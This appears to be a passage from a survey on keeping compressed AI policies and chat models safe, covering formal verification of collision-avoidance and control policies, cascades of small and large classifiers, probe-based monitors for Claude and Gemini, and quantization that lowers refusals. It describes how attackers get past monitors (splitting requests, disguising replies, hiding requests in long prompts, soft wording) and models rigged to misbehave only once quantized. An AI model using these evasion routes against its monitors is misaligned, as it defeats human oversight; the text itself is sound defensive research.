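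They also tested how well random simulation would have found these failures. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude, and another 100 with changing altitude.

| | Same altitude | Changing altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per 1.5 million simulations | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Highest speed of the protected aircraft in any simulated collision | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
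| Speed in a collision found by searching backwards | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

When altitude changed, a single batch of 1.5 million simulations would have contained no collisions about 93% of the time. These rates do not measure how often the networks would fail in real traffic, because the simulations sampled the whole operating range evenly.

These results prove that the networks are unsafe, but not that compression made them unsafe. The paper doesn't report running the original table on the same encounters, even in the appendix, which traces four collisions second by second, so the table might have failed too. In one trace, the networks command a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range and the aircraft still collide, so Bak and Tran suggest extending the system's range. Even a network that copied the table perfectly would have this problem if the table has the same range.

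In another trace, the networks seem a more likely cause of the collision. The advisory flips from a weak left turn to a strong right turn just as the angle to the intruder passes from −180 to 180 degrees. These are the same direction, but the network receives them as opposite ends of its input range. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision.

### A proof that stopped after ten steps

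A proof covers only the length of time chosen for it. Bastani and colleagues proved that their VIPER tree for balancing a pole on a cart was correct for the first 10 steps. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) used VIPER to make new trees and checked them for up to 200 steps.

The verifier works forwards from a box that contains every possible starting state. It cuts the box wherever the tree's tests divide it, so that each piece has a single action. It then computes a new box for each piece that encloses every state the piece could reach in one step. It repeats this until a box contains a state in which the pole has fallen or the cart has left its track. The boxes are slightly larger than the sets of states they enclose, so a "safe" verdict is a proof, but an "unsafe" one could be a false alarm.

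König and colleagues chose three VIPER trees with nearly perfect average scores. The verifier proved all three safe for 10 steps but could not prove any of them safe for 200. For two of them, the researchers found runs that failed before step 200. One of these trees failed from only 12 of 100 million random starting states. A test of 1,000 such runs would have about a 1 in 8,300 chance of revealing a failure.

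A failed proof can also identify the rare cases that targeted training needs. VESPA traces each failing box back several steps, to states from which the policy might still recover. It then starts half of its new training runs from those states and checks the retrained tree. On the cart-and-pole task, this raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7. The same loop without the failing states reached at least 85.2.

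In another task, a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley within 200 steps. The verifier could not prove that any of the 12 original trees did this from every starting position. After the trees were retrained with the failing states, it proved that the car would always get out in 53 of 60 runs, compared with 46 of 60 when they were retrained without those states. The failing states helped, but ordinary retraining and repeated checks accounted for most of the improvement. These trees were trained directly rather than distilled from a network, so the result may not apply to a tree that has to copy an original.

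Retraining to get longer proofs on the cart-and-pole task lowered the average score from 496 to 423 out of 500, probably because the retraining runs ended at step 200, while the score is measured over 500 steps.

### Checking a policy before and after pruning

Model checking calculates the exact probability of an event by examining every state that a policy can reach in a model of the world. Gross and Spieker (2024) use it in *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies* to measure how pruning affects safety.

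The tool VERINTER needs a model that gives the probability of each next state after each action. It starts from the initial state, looks up the policy's action, and adds every state that could follow. It repeats this for each added state until it finds no new ones. The result is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. The program Storm then calculates, for example, the probability of a collision. After pruning, VERINTER builds a new chain, because the pruned policy may reach states that the original never did.

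Suppose an intruder appears on 1 flight in 1,000. The original policy turns away and still collides in 1% of those flights, while a pruned copy no longer turns and collides in 50%. Over all flights, the collision probabilities are 0.001% and 0.05%. Model checking would compute this difference exactly, without relying on intruders appearing in a simulation.

However, both policies would pass a requirement that collisions stay below 1% overall. A property that averages over all flights can hide a lost behaviour just as an accuracy score can, even if the calculation is exact. To check the turn, the developer should start the model with an intruder present.

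Gross and Spieker tested VERINTER on five small simulated tasks. In one, the original policy avoided collisions with a probability of 0.68, which fell to 0.25 when they cut every connection from one input. In a taxi task, cutting the input for the passenger's horizontal position left the probability of completing two jobs at 1. These results show that VERINTER can distinguish harmless cuts from harmful ones, but they are weak evidence of how much damage ordinary pruning does, because cutting an input is more like removing a sensor than compressing a network.

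In the taxi task, ordinary pruning kept the original level of safety for longer when it deleted the smallest weights than when it deleted weights at random. No layer was consistently more important than the others. A developer can therefore prune a little at a time and stop when the calculated risk gets too high, but may not be able to predict which weights are safe to remove.

### From a tree back to the network

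When a large network is too hard to check, one option is to distil it into a tree, prove that the tree is safe, and keep using the network. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) reports an attempt at this with networks that control groups of drones. The drones move around a 20-by-20 grid, exchange messages and try to capture three targets without colliding.

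Farooq and Iqbal trained a tree for each drone on 100,000 of the network's decisions. With 50 hand-designed features as input, the trees agreed with the networks 97.9% of the time. They then used a model checker to calculate how the trees would behave, and compared the results with 10,000 simulation runs of the original networks.

| Five drones | Trees, calculated | Networks, simulated |
|---|---|---|
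| Any collision | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Leaving the permitted area | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Keeping the minimum separation throughout | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Capturing all three targets in time | 43.8% | 48.2% |

The safety figures are close, partly because only 7% of the disagreements between trees and networks occurred when another drone was within two squares.

This is good evidence about the networks, but it is not a proof. Suppose a tree and a network start from the same state. Until they first disagree, they go through the same states, so the network can have a collision that the tree avoids only after a disagreement. The chance of at least one disagreement during a run is no more than the number of steps, H, multiplied by the disagreement rate, ε. This gives

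network's collision probability ≤ tree's collision probability + H · ε

With 200 steps and a disagreement rate of 2.1%, the limit is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. A probability cannot exceed 1, so this limit guarantees nothing, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. The tree would need to agree with the network about 99.9965% of the time for the limit to guarantee a collision rate below their 1% threshold. They therefore used simulation, which can confirm a collision rate of around 0.2% but cannot rule out a rare situation that did not occur in the runs.

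The calculation for the trees is not a strict proof either. To keep it manageable, Farooq and Iqbal checked the drones in pairs and represented the others with a statistical model estimated from 1,000 runs. For seven drones, the collision probabilities of all the pairs added up to 0.41%, and they put the statistical model's error at no more than 1.68 percentage points. They say the total would still be well below 1% with this error, but 0.41% plus 1.68 percentage points is 2.09%.

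Developers can avoid having to transfer a proof from the decision trees to the network by using the trees to control the drones. Disagreement between the two would then no longer affect safety, though the drones would be somewhat less likely to capture every target. If developers use the network instead, the proof does not cover the policy that controls the drones.

### Bounding the gap between two networks

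Differential verification compares the original and simplified networks directly. It tries to prove that their outputs differ by at most a set amount for every input in a given range. Paulsen, Wang and Wang published a method of this kind, ReluDiff, in 2020.

Tracking the difference between two networks' outputs can give a tighter bound than checking each network separately. Suppose a network with a single weight computes 0.337x and its quantized copy computes 0.3x, where x can be anything from 0 to 10. The original's output lies between 0 and 3.37 and the copy's between 0 and 3, so from these ranges alone, the outputs could differ by as much as 3.37. Tracking the difference directly gives 0.037x, which is never more than 0.37.

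A bound like this can protect a rare action without anyone listing the states where that action is needed. With a bound of 0.37 on every score, no decision with a margin above 0.74 can change. If someone has proved that the original turns away from every nearby intruder with a margin above 0.74, the copy must turn away too. Where the margin is smaller, the bound does not show whether the copy will make the same decision as the original.

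The bounds become less precise with each layer. Suppose the next layer multiplies the result by 2 in the original and by 2.1 in the copy. The true difference is now 0.044x, or at most 0.44. But if we only know the ranges from the previous layer, we can only conclude that the difference lies between −0.3 and 0.74. Dividing the inputs into smaller ranges gives tighter bounds, but the number of pieces rises quickly when there are many inputs. The approach therefore suits small networks and mild changes, such as fine rounding. In a chat model with dozens of layers, bounds calculated this way would probably be too wide to be useful.

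Even a perfect bound proves only that the simplified policy stays close to the original. If the original has a dangerous fault, the simplified policy will probably have it too.

### Models, properties and the number of states

Any of these proofs can fail in practice if the model of the world is wrong. *dtControl 2.0* used formulas from physics as the tree's tests and reduced the cruise control to 11 nodes with no loss of performance. The tree was so easy to follow that it revealed a bug in the original model. A proof based on that model would have been mathematically correct but would not have described the real car. Simplifying a policy until a person can read it is therefore useful even when a computer can already check a larger version.

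The developer also has to write down exactly what the policy must not do. This is easy when the rule is a minimum distance of 500 feet. No comparable formula separates harmful requests from harmless ones, so these methods cannot yet prove that a compressed chat model will refuse whenever it should. A developer could try to prove that the model refuses every close variation of a known harmful request, but the proof would again depend on a list of cases.

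The number of states is often the first limit developers run into when they try to prove a policy safe. VESPA's verifier ran out of memory in 40 of its 48 runs on the cart-and-pole task, which has only four state variables. Farooq and Iqbal needed almost four hours to check seven drones, even though they checked the drones in pairs on a small grid.

In *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiong and Jagannathan (2021) avoid having to verify a complex neural policy by proving that a simple backup controller is safe. Earlier researchers had distilled such backups from the neural policy, but Xiong and Jagannathan report that distillation often fails to produce a controller they can verify when the policy has complex goals besides safety. They therefore design linear controllers directly and prove that switching between them in a fixed order keeps the system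 safe for a set number of steps.

The neural policy still chooses most of the actions. Before each action, a program calculates where it could lead, allowing for random disturbances. If it might lead outside the states that the proof covers, the backup acts instead. During training, neural policies without this protection broke the safety rules on every task, between 3 and 3.6 million times, while the protected ones never did.

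A policy that lost its evasive turn through compression would be much less dangerous with such a backup, because the backup would take over before the turn became necessary. The largest system that Xiong and Jagannathan verified was 32 stacked copies of a helicopter model, with 896 state variables in total. Verifying it took about 49 minutes on average, and doubling the number of copies exceeded their one-hour limit. The method can handle so many variables because it assumes that the system's motion follows linear equations and that disturbances stay within a known size. The proof therefore doesn't cover gusts of wind that exceed that size.

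## The view that a larger model should stand behind the small one

Xiong and Jagannathan's backup controller works because they proved which states it can keep safe. Chat models and most image classifiers have no such proof. Supporters of a larger backup model accept that the small model will sometimes fail, and try to detect when it might. In this arrangement, called a cascade, the small model handles most inputs and passes the doubtful ones to a larger model, which can be the original.

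A cascade can restore behaviour that compression removed. Suppose a small filter no longer recognises a rare kind of attack but still gives such inputs an unusual score. If the developer sends inputs with unusual scores to the original model, that model can flag the attack. The cascade will still miss any such attack that the filter gives an ordinary score.

### What a cascade costs and what it can catch

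Running both models costs, on average,

cost per input = cost of the small model + f · cost of the large model

where f is the share of inputs that the small model passes on. If the small model costs a hundredth as much as the large one and passes on 5% of inputs, the cascade costs 6% as much as running the large model on everything.

The cascade catches a harmful input only if the small model passes it on and the large model then flags it:

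share caught = share of harmful inputs passed on × share of those that the large model flags

Suppose the small model passes 95% of harmful inputs to the large model, which flags 98% of those it receives. Out of 1,000 harmful inputs, 950 reach the large model and it flags 931, so the cascade catches 93.1%. Even a perfect large model would flag only those 950, so improving the large model cannot raise the cascade's catch rate above 95%.

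The developer can raise this limit by passing more inputs to the large model. Most of the extra inputs will be harmless, but the large model can clear them, so false alarms use computation rather than block users. The small model can therefore have a much lower threshold for flagging inputs than a filter that works alone.

The result also depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose both run on all 1,000 harmful inputs, and the small one misses 50 while the large one misses 20. The table shows how many they catch together.

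| | Both must flag the input | Either can flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes overlap as much as possible | 950 | 980 |
| Mistakes are independent | 931 | 999 |
| Mistakes never overlap | 930 | 1,000 |

A plain cascade flags an input only if both models flag it, so it catches slightly less when their mistakes are independent. Independence helps when either model can flag an input on its own, or when the system combines their scores. Getting that benefit on every input means running both models each time, which makes sense only if one of them takes almost no compute.

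A simple way to choose which inputs to send to the larger model is to pick those where the small model has a narrow margin. This would have worked well for Clef-flash, where quantization mostly changed decisions that already had narrow margins. It would work badly for a student model that makes wrong decisions with wide margins, perhaps because its training data never included two sensors failing together.

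### A probe in front of a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that Anthropic built to stop its Claude chat models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The lightweight stage is a probe, a small classifier that reads the chat model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The chat model computes these anyway, so the probe adds very little work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion.

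The system works in four steps:

1. The probe scores every exchange while the chat model writes its reply. Its score is w · h + b, where h is the list of activations and training sets w and b. The system averages recent scores so that one odd token does not trigger an alarm.
2. If the score stays below a threshold, the reply continues.
3. If the score exceeds the threshold, a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, reads the request and the reply together.
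4. The system combines the two scores and blocks the reply if the result is too high:

final score = 0.55 · probe score + 0.45 · classifier score

Suppose the system blocks replies with a final score above 0. If the probe gives 1.0 and the classifier −1.0, the final score is 0.10 and the system blocks the reply, although the classifier alone would have allowed it. The probe can therefore correct some of the classifier's mistakes, but the classifier cannot correct the probe when the probe's score is too low to trigger the classifier.

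Combining scores helps most when the two models err on different inputs. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. The probe's scores were less correlated with the small classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. Together, the probe and the small classifier also missed fewer attacks than the two classifiers did, and used less compute. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same test data, which probably makes all the combinations look slightly better than they are.

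On this fixed test set, the cascade stopped more attacks than the small classifier alone and used about a hundredth of the computation. The reduction is smaller on real traffic. In a month-long trial, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, so the cascade could reduce computation by at most about 18-fold compared with running the same classifier on everything. An earlier cascade used a language model as its first stage. That model needed about a third as much computation as the larger classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic, for a total of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the larger classifier's computation. With a probe, the total is about 0.055, which agrees with the eightfold reduction Cunningham and colleagues report.

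They also paid people to attack each system. In the table, an attack is serious if it obtained answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Costs are relative to the oldest system's.

| System | Cost | Serious attacks found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and reply | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
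| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Attackers beat the oldest system by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces or disguising the reply. Reading the request and reply together makes both attacks harder.

The evidence that the probe cascade costs less is much stronger than the evidence that it is more secure. If it were no more secure than the cascade of two language models, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 serious attacks on average, and one or none about half the time. The researchers also changed the questions and payments during the project. No attacker obtained detailed answers to all eight questions from the probe cascade, whereas experts outside the paid programme obtained them from the cascade of two language models,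 with considerable effort and automated tools.

### Two thresholds for Gemini

Google DeepMind uses a slightly different rule in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which studies requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Google's chat model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade treats a request as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, and as harmful if it is above an upper one. A large language model decides the cases in between. The large model therefore doesn't have to check obvious attacks or obviously harmless requests, but a harmless request that scores above the upper threshold is treated as harmful without further checking.

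The best cascade sent about 8% of requests to the large model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and had a lower error than either Flash or the probe alone. A cheaper setting also beat Flash, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. But the error bars overlap for most settings, so the ranking is uncertain.

The measure of error also counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. Kramár and colleagues write in their introduction that the cascade misses fewer attacks than the language model alone, but the chart they cite shows this weighted error, which could fall because of fewer false alarms even if the cascade missed more attacks.

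Their tests of individual classifiers show how a low-compute first stage can have a rare failure of its own. The table gives the share of attacks each classifier missed.

| | Short prompts | Very long prompts | Long conversations | Attacks rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Probe that looks for the worst passage | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
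| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

Both probes were trained only on short prompts and conversations. Suppose a harmful request of 50 tokens, each scoring 4, sits in a prompt of 900,000 tokens that otherwise score −1. The probe that averages over the whole prompt gives −0.9997, almost the same as for a harmless prompt, so no sensible threshold would separate the two. The better probe averages over only 10 tokens at a time and takes the highest result, which is 4. A developer who tested the first probe on short prompts would have found it usable as a first stage, but it would then have missed nearly every attack inside a long prompt.

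This work informed the probes Google has put into Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues warn that their methods do not substantially reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. If such an attacker can get a request past the probe, it does not also have to get past the large model.

### Monitors that catch what the model already refuses

A compressed chat model usually still refuses most harmful requests, so a monitor is useful only if it catches the ones the chat model answers. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested whether monitors do this.

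Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public collections and used a language model to write indirect, direct and blunt versions of each, all with the same aim. Karne sent each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B, a Google chat model, and counted it as answered if at least one reply complied. The model answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused 344 requests in their blunt form but answered them in a softer one. For 297 of these, two automatic graders both judged at least one answer harmful by the standard of the original request.

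Seven monitors then scored the requests, each with a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary prompts. The middle columns of the table below cover the indirect wording. The last column shows how many of the 344 requests got past the monitor in a wording that the model answered.

| Monitor | Flagged, if the model refused | Flagged, if the model answered | Missed out of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
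| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 261 |

Ordinary recall doesn't measure how much a guard model adds to the main model's own refusals. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt requests, or about 608. But Gemma answered only 12 of the blunt requests, and Llama Guard 3 caught 6 of those 12. About 99% of its alarms were for requests that Gemma would have refused anyway.

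Karne's explanation is that both the chat model and the monitors treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. To test this, Karne measured the average change in Qwen3Guard's activations from the indirect to the blunt version of a request. Adding that change to the activations for indirect requests, without altering the text, raised the share flagged from 26% to 100%. The test covered only one monitor, but its result fits the others.

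Using two monitors together helped little. When a flag from either monitor was enough and the pair could flag at most 1% of ordinary prompts, the best pair missed 163 of the 344 requests, more than gpt-oss-safeguard missed alone. Averaging the two monitors' scores beat the best single monitor for only one of the 21 pairs, which missed 133 requests.

The detailed results are more encouraging than Karne's conclusion that the monitors share a blind spot. If the best pair's mistakes had been independent, it would have missed 149 requests instead of 163. Across all 21 pairs, the difference from independence was never more than 23 requests, and six pairs showed no extra overlap. Soft wording lowers every monitor's recall, but the monitors often miss different softly worded requests. Pairs do badly largely because each monitor has to be less sensitive to keep the pair's false alarms at 1%.

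A monitor can probably do better than those in Karne's study. When Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings, its recall on new requests that the model answered rose from 24% to 89%. The monitors in the study read only the request, while the classifier that Cunningham and colleagues use also reads the reply. Working instructions for a weapon are recognisable even if the request was polite. Their probe also reads activations from every layer, while the two trained probes in Karne's main comparison each read only one layer.

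Karne did not test compressed models, but the result probably matters for them. Compression tends to change decisions with narrow margins, so the refusals it removes are likely to be for borderline requests, which are also hard for monitors to classify. A developer can check this by using the paired comparison to find the requests that only the original refuses, then measuring the monitor's recall on them. In the earlier example, Build B failed to refuse 90 requests that the original refused. If a monitor flags 95% of all harmful requests but only 30 of those 90, the other 60 are neither refused nor flagged.

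### A fallback table for ACAS Xu

In aviation, the developer can sometimes work out in advance where the small model is not accurate enough. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* proposes doing this for the collision-avoidance networks, with the aircraft carrying both the networks and a small extract from the original score table. Pagetti (2023) describes the extract as a backup for cases where the networks do not copy the table well.

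The method divides the possible states into boxes whose corners are points in the table. For each box, verification software tries to prove that the network can issue only advisories that the table also gives for that box. A fast program settles the easy boxes in about 15 minutes, and slower, exact programs check the rest. If the proof fails, the box goes on a list. In flight, a simple check finds the current box and uses the table if the box is on the list and the network otherwise.

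Within the range that the proof covers, the list includes every box where the network might depart from the table's advice. The cascade therefore misses no departures there, even if the network does not recognise that a state is doubtful. This matters because the networks agreed with the table less often at short range, where the aircraft most needs the right advice.

The list can also be very short. At 24 bytes per box, the list for an earlier network took up 974 kB, or roughly 40,000 of the 304,000 boxes. The lists for two new networks took up about 4 kB each, or roughly 170 boxes. The developers trained the new networks on every point in the table and encouraged overfitting, since the only aim was to copy the table.

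The experiment covered only encounters with no vertical separation in which the two aircraft flew at 438 and 414 feet per second. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* argues that these speeds are usually the worst case, but Bak and Tran found a collision at 114 and 1,100 feet per second. Covering all speeds would take about 36.8 billion boxes. The exact checks took at least 48 hours for 304,000 boxes, so at the same rate the full set would take more than 600 years. Splitting the work among many machines or using a faster verifier would reduce that time.

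Falling back to the table also restores the table's own faults.

### Checking the small model after release

A cascade handles inputs that have been flagged as doubtful. Developers also need to find unexpected failures, and real traffic contains inputs that no test set includes.

One approach is a shadow deployment, in which a new system runs on real traffic but its decisions have no effect. Cunningham and colleagues ran the probe cascade this way from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 to measure its refusal rate, which was 0.05%, and the share of exchanges it passed on, which was 5.5%. Such a trial gives a good estimate of compute use and false alarms, but a much less informative one of missed attacks, because nobody knows the right verdict for most of the exchanges.

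After release, a developer can keep running the original model on a sample of inputs and compare its decisions with the small model's, but random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare failures. If the small model receives 1 million inputs a day, of which 100 are critical, a random 1% sample contains one critical input on average and none on about 37% of days. If the small model mishandles 10 of the 100 critical inputs each day, it takes about 30 days to have a 95% chance of sampling even one of these failures, and about 300 will have occurred by then.

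The sample should therefore favour suspect inputs. Suppose the developer uses a probe score or a narrow margin to pick out the 5,000 most suspect inputs each day, and these include 80 of the 100 critical ones. The developer runs the original on those and on 5,000 others chosen at random. The original runs on as many inputs as before, but the comparison now covers about 80 critical inputs a day instead of one.

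The random half is still necessary because only it can reveal what the suspicion score misses, but it is slow. The other 995,000 inputs contain 20 critical ones, and a random 5,000 will include one of them about once every ten days. Each sampled input represents 199 inputs, so finding one critical input would suggest that the score had missed 199 that day. The daily estimates average out to 20 only over a long period, and the developer would need months of data to trust them.

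For each disagreement, the log should record the input, both decisions, both margins and the build. Someone then has to judge which model was right, since a disagreement may be harmless churn or even an improvement. For a driving policy, the log contains the same kind of examples that DAgger collects, so the developer can use them to train the next build.

The developer should also decide before release what will trigger a change. Suppose a loss of 2% of critical decisions is tolerable and a loss of 5% is not. With 80 critical inputs a day, the comparison covers 560 a week, so the developer would expect about 11 losses at the tolerable rate and 28 at the intolerable one. A rule to withdraw the build after 20 or more losses in a week would remove a tolerable build in about 1 week out of 100 and an intolerable one in about 95 out of 100. A random sample of the same size would include only about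 one loss every three weeks from the intolerable build, too few for any such rule.

A narrower response can come sooner. After one confirmed loss involving, say, a dangerous chemical, the developer could send every request on that subject to the original model while someone investigates. This works only if the original is still available and has spare capacity. If it normally handles 5.5% of traffic, withdrawing the small model increases the original's load about 18-fold.

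Sampling also finds a failure only after it has happened. That may be acceptable for a chat filter that makes many small mistakes, but for an aircraft the first failure could be a collision. An aircraft's fallback has to be on board and act before the advisory takes effect.

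## Does retained quality show that safety behaviour was retained?

Backup models, targeted training and proofs all cost money. A developer could skip them if an ordinary quality test also showed that a compressed model had kept its safety behaviour, and many developers already assume it does.

Early audits partly supported the assumption. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong et al., 2024) compared compressed language models with their originals on eight aspects of trustworthiness and found that moderate quantization did little harm. Later audits had mixed results. Kaya cites one of 66 quantized models in which no method was consistently the safest, and others in which quantized models refused less often, about as often, or more often than the originals. An attacker can also exploit rounding by preparing a model that behaves well at full precision but badly once quantized.

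### Nine builds with good quality and fewer refusals

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether retained quality indicates retained safety, using 51 combinations of model and number format. The six models came from four families, and the largest had about 7 billion weights. Six combinations served as baselines. Another 34 used GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers, at levels from 8 bits down to 2. The remaining 11 used AWQ or GPTQ, two 4-bit methods that use sample texts to guide how weights are rounded.

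Kadadekar measured quality with a coherence score and with BERTScore and ROUGE-L, which compare a model's text with a reference text. The safety tests covered harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), truthfulness and social bias. A build counts as a hidden danger if its quality is at most 2 points below the original's but its refusal rate has fallen by at least 10 points. It counts as a near case if its quality has fallen by 2 to 5 points.

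| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF, 3-bit | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
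| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF, 2-bit | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| Mistral 7B (near case) | GGUF, 2-bit | −2.12 | −11.36 |

Nine builds met the rule, including seven of the 11 that used AWQ or GPTQ. Chance is unlikely to explain their losses in refusal. Every change in the last column is a multiple of 1/220, which suggests that Kadadekar measured refusal on 220 requests per build. If so, the smallest loss among the nine was a net 27 refusals, which would be significant in a McNemar test unless more than about 190 of the 220 verdicts had changed.

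However, the three builds that lost more than 50 points of refusal also gained between 3 and 8 points of BERTScore, which the rule allows because it doesn't limit how far quality may rise. There is no obvious reason why rounding would move a model's text that much closer to the reference, so a developer who saw a gain of 8 points should suspect that the model's behaviour had changed. If quality had to stay within 2 points in either direction, five of the nine builds would remain, with refusal losses of 12 to 23 points. These would still show that the assumption can fail.

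Kadadekar also paired each quality measure with each safety measure, and in all 36 pairings the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. This is weak evidence that the direction of the relationship differs between models. If quality and safety were unrelated, the signs for all six models would agree only about 3% of the time, so we would still expect about 35 of the 36 pairings to be split. Quality would be useless as a check on safety in that case too, but it would not mean that the two move in opposite directions in some models.

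AWQ and GPTQ do not always cause this kind of damage. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that Gemma 7B replied safely to 92.9% of a set of English jailbreak prompts, compared with 93.7% for its AWQ version and 93.4% for its GPTQ version. For Llama 3.1 8B, AWQ lowered the figure from 83.3% to 80.6%, a drop smaller than the standard deviation of the original model's score.

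### Errors in counting refusals

Any of these results could be wrong if refusals were miscounted. Kadadekar's main judge was another language model, Gemma 3 12B. As a check, Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 items. The two judges agreed on 89.9% of them, and all ten builds in the table kept their classification. Sonnet was mostly stricter about harmful answers that came with a disclaimer.

Some of Kadadekar's figures are hard to reconcile, though. By the judge's count, no 3-bit GGUF build changed its refusal rate by more than 8.2 points and no GPTQ build by more than 51.4, but the table of hidden dangers lists losses of 13.6 and 68.2 points for builds in these formats. The larger numbers seem to come from a phrase-matching count that Kadadekar kept alongside the judge's. The two counts differed by 65 points for one Mistral build. By the judge's count, the 3-bit Llama build would not be a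 hidden danger.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, explain how a count can create an effect that isn't there. Let r be the true refusal rate, s the share of refusals that a detector recognises, and c the share of other replies that it correctly leaves alone. Then

measured rate = s · r + (1 − c) · (1 − r)

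If s and c are the same for the original and the build, a detector that does better than chance can only shrink a real difference. If they differ, the measured refusal rates can differ even when the true rates are equal. Suppose both models refuse 80% of requests, but the build words its refusals in less familiar ways, so the detector recognises 90% of the original's refusals and only 80% of the build's. With no false alarms, the measured rates are 72% and 64%, an apparent loss of 8 percentage points.

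Abbas and colleagues tested eight chat models with fewer than 2 billion weights, and had two people label 100 of the replies. A typical phrase list found only a third of the refusals, although the researchers had deliberately included replies in the sample that such lists handle badly. It missed refusals with a curly apostrophe in "can't" and those that began after a long preamble. The corrected detector showed a 4.7-point fall in refusals at 4 bits. Using the human labels to correct for the detector's errors, the researchers estimated that harmful compliance rose by 2.6 points. The two labellers often disagreed, so this estimate is uncertain.

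Part of the gap between 4.7 and 2.6 exists because a reply can be neither a refusal nor harmful. If Kadadekar's refusal losses overstate the rise in harmful answers by a similar factor, losses of 12 to 16 points would mean a rise of less than 10 points, but losses above 50 points would still mean a serious rise.

Quality scores also depend on the scoring method. Abbas and colleagues tested whether SmolLM2-1.7B, a small chat model, preferred correct answers to invented ones on 2,000 questions. After 4-bit quantization, its accuracy rose by 9.8 points under one scoring method and fell by 13.6 points under another. A developer's choice of method could therefore determine whether quality appears to have stayed within 2 points.

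### Measurements inside the model

Kadadekar tried four internal measurements on 17 original, AWQ and GPTQ versions, and none separated the dangerous builds from the others, so they could not replace counting refusals. One measurement used the refusal direction, a pattern in the activations that distinguishes requests a model refuses from those it answers. This direction was almost the same in every build as in its original, with a cosine similarity above 0.97, even in builds that had lost most of their refusals. The neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless requests had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but they also had more in the harmless builds.

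Kaya similarly found that quantization moved activations along the refusal direction in the expected way when refusals changed, but also did so in some builds whose behaviour stayed the same. One reason may be that recognising danger and refusing are partly separate. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a quantized model can represent a request as dangerous and still answer it, so the paper compares its internal measure of recognition with the model's replies.

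Kadadekar had more success with a screen based on the wording of refusals. It combines four features, including how long the refusals are and how many start with the most common opening phrase. When a build lost refusals, the wording of the remaining ones tended to vary more. The screen flagged all ten builds in the table for a full safety test and rated 23 of the 45 builds low-risk.

However, Kadadekar tuned the screen on the same 45 builds. A check that left out one build at a time gave the same result, but the choice of features and the cutoff still came from the whole set. A much simpler rule is to test every AWQ or GPTQ build and every build with 3 bits or fewer. It would also have caught all ten and left 22 builds untested. This rule also comes from looking at the results, so neither has been shown to work on new models. The screen needs each build's replies to harmful requests, so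 it saves only the work of judging them.

### Testing whether rounding itself is responsible

Kaya experimented with three chat models of 3 to 4 billion weights to find out whether any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding pushes a given model towards refusing more or less often, or whether the effect depends on the exact pattern of rounding errors.

Kaya used two settings. In one, the experimenter wrote a compliant opening for the model's reply and the model continued it. In the other, the model replied unaided to disguised harmful requests. 8-bit copies served as controls because their errors are so small that their predictions of ordinary text hardly change. The net shift for these copies was never clearly different from zero.

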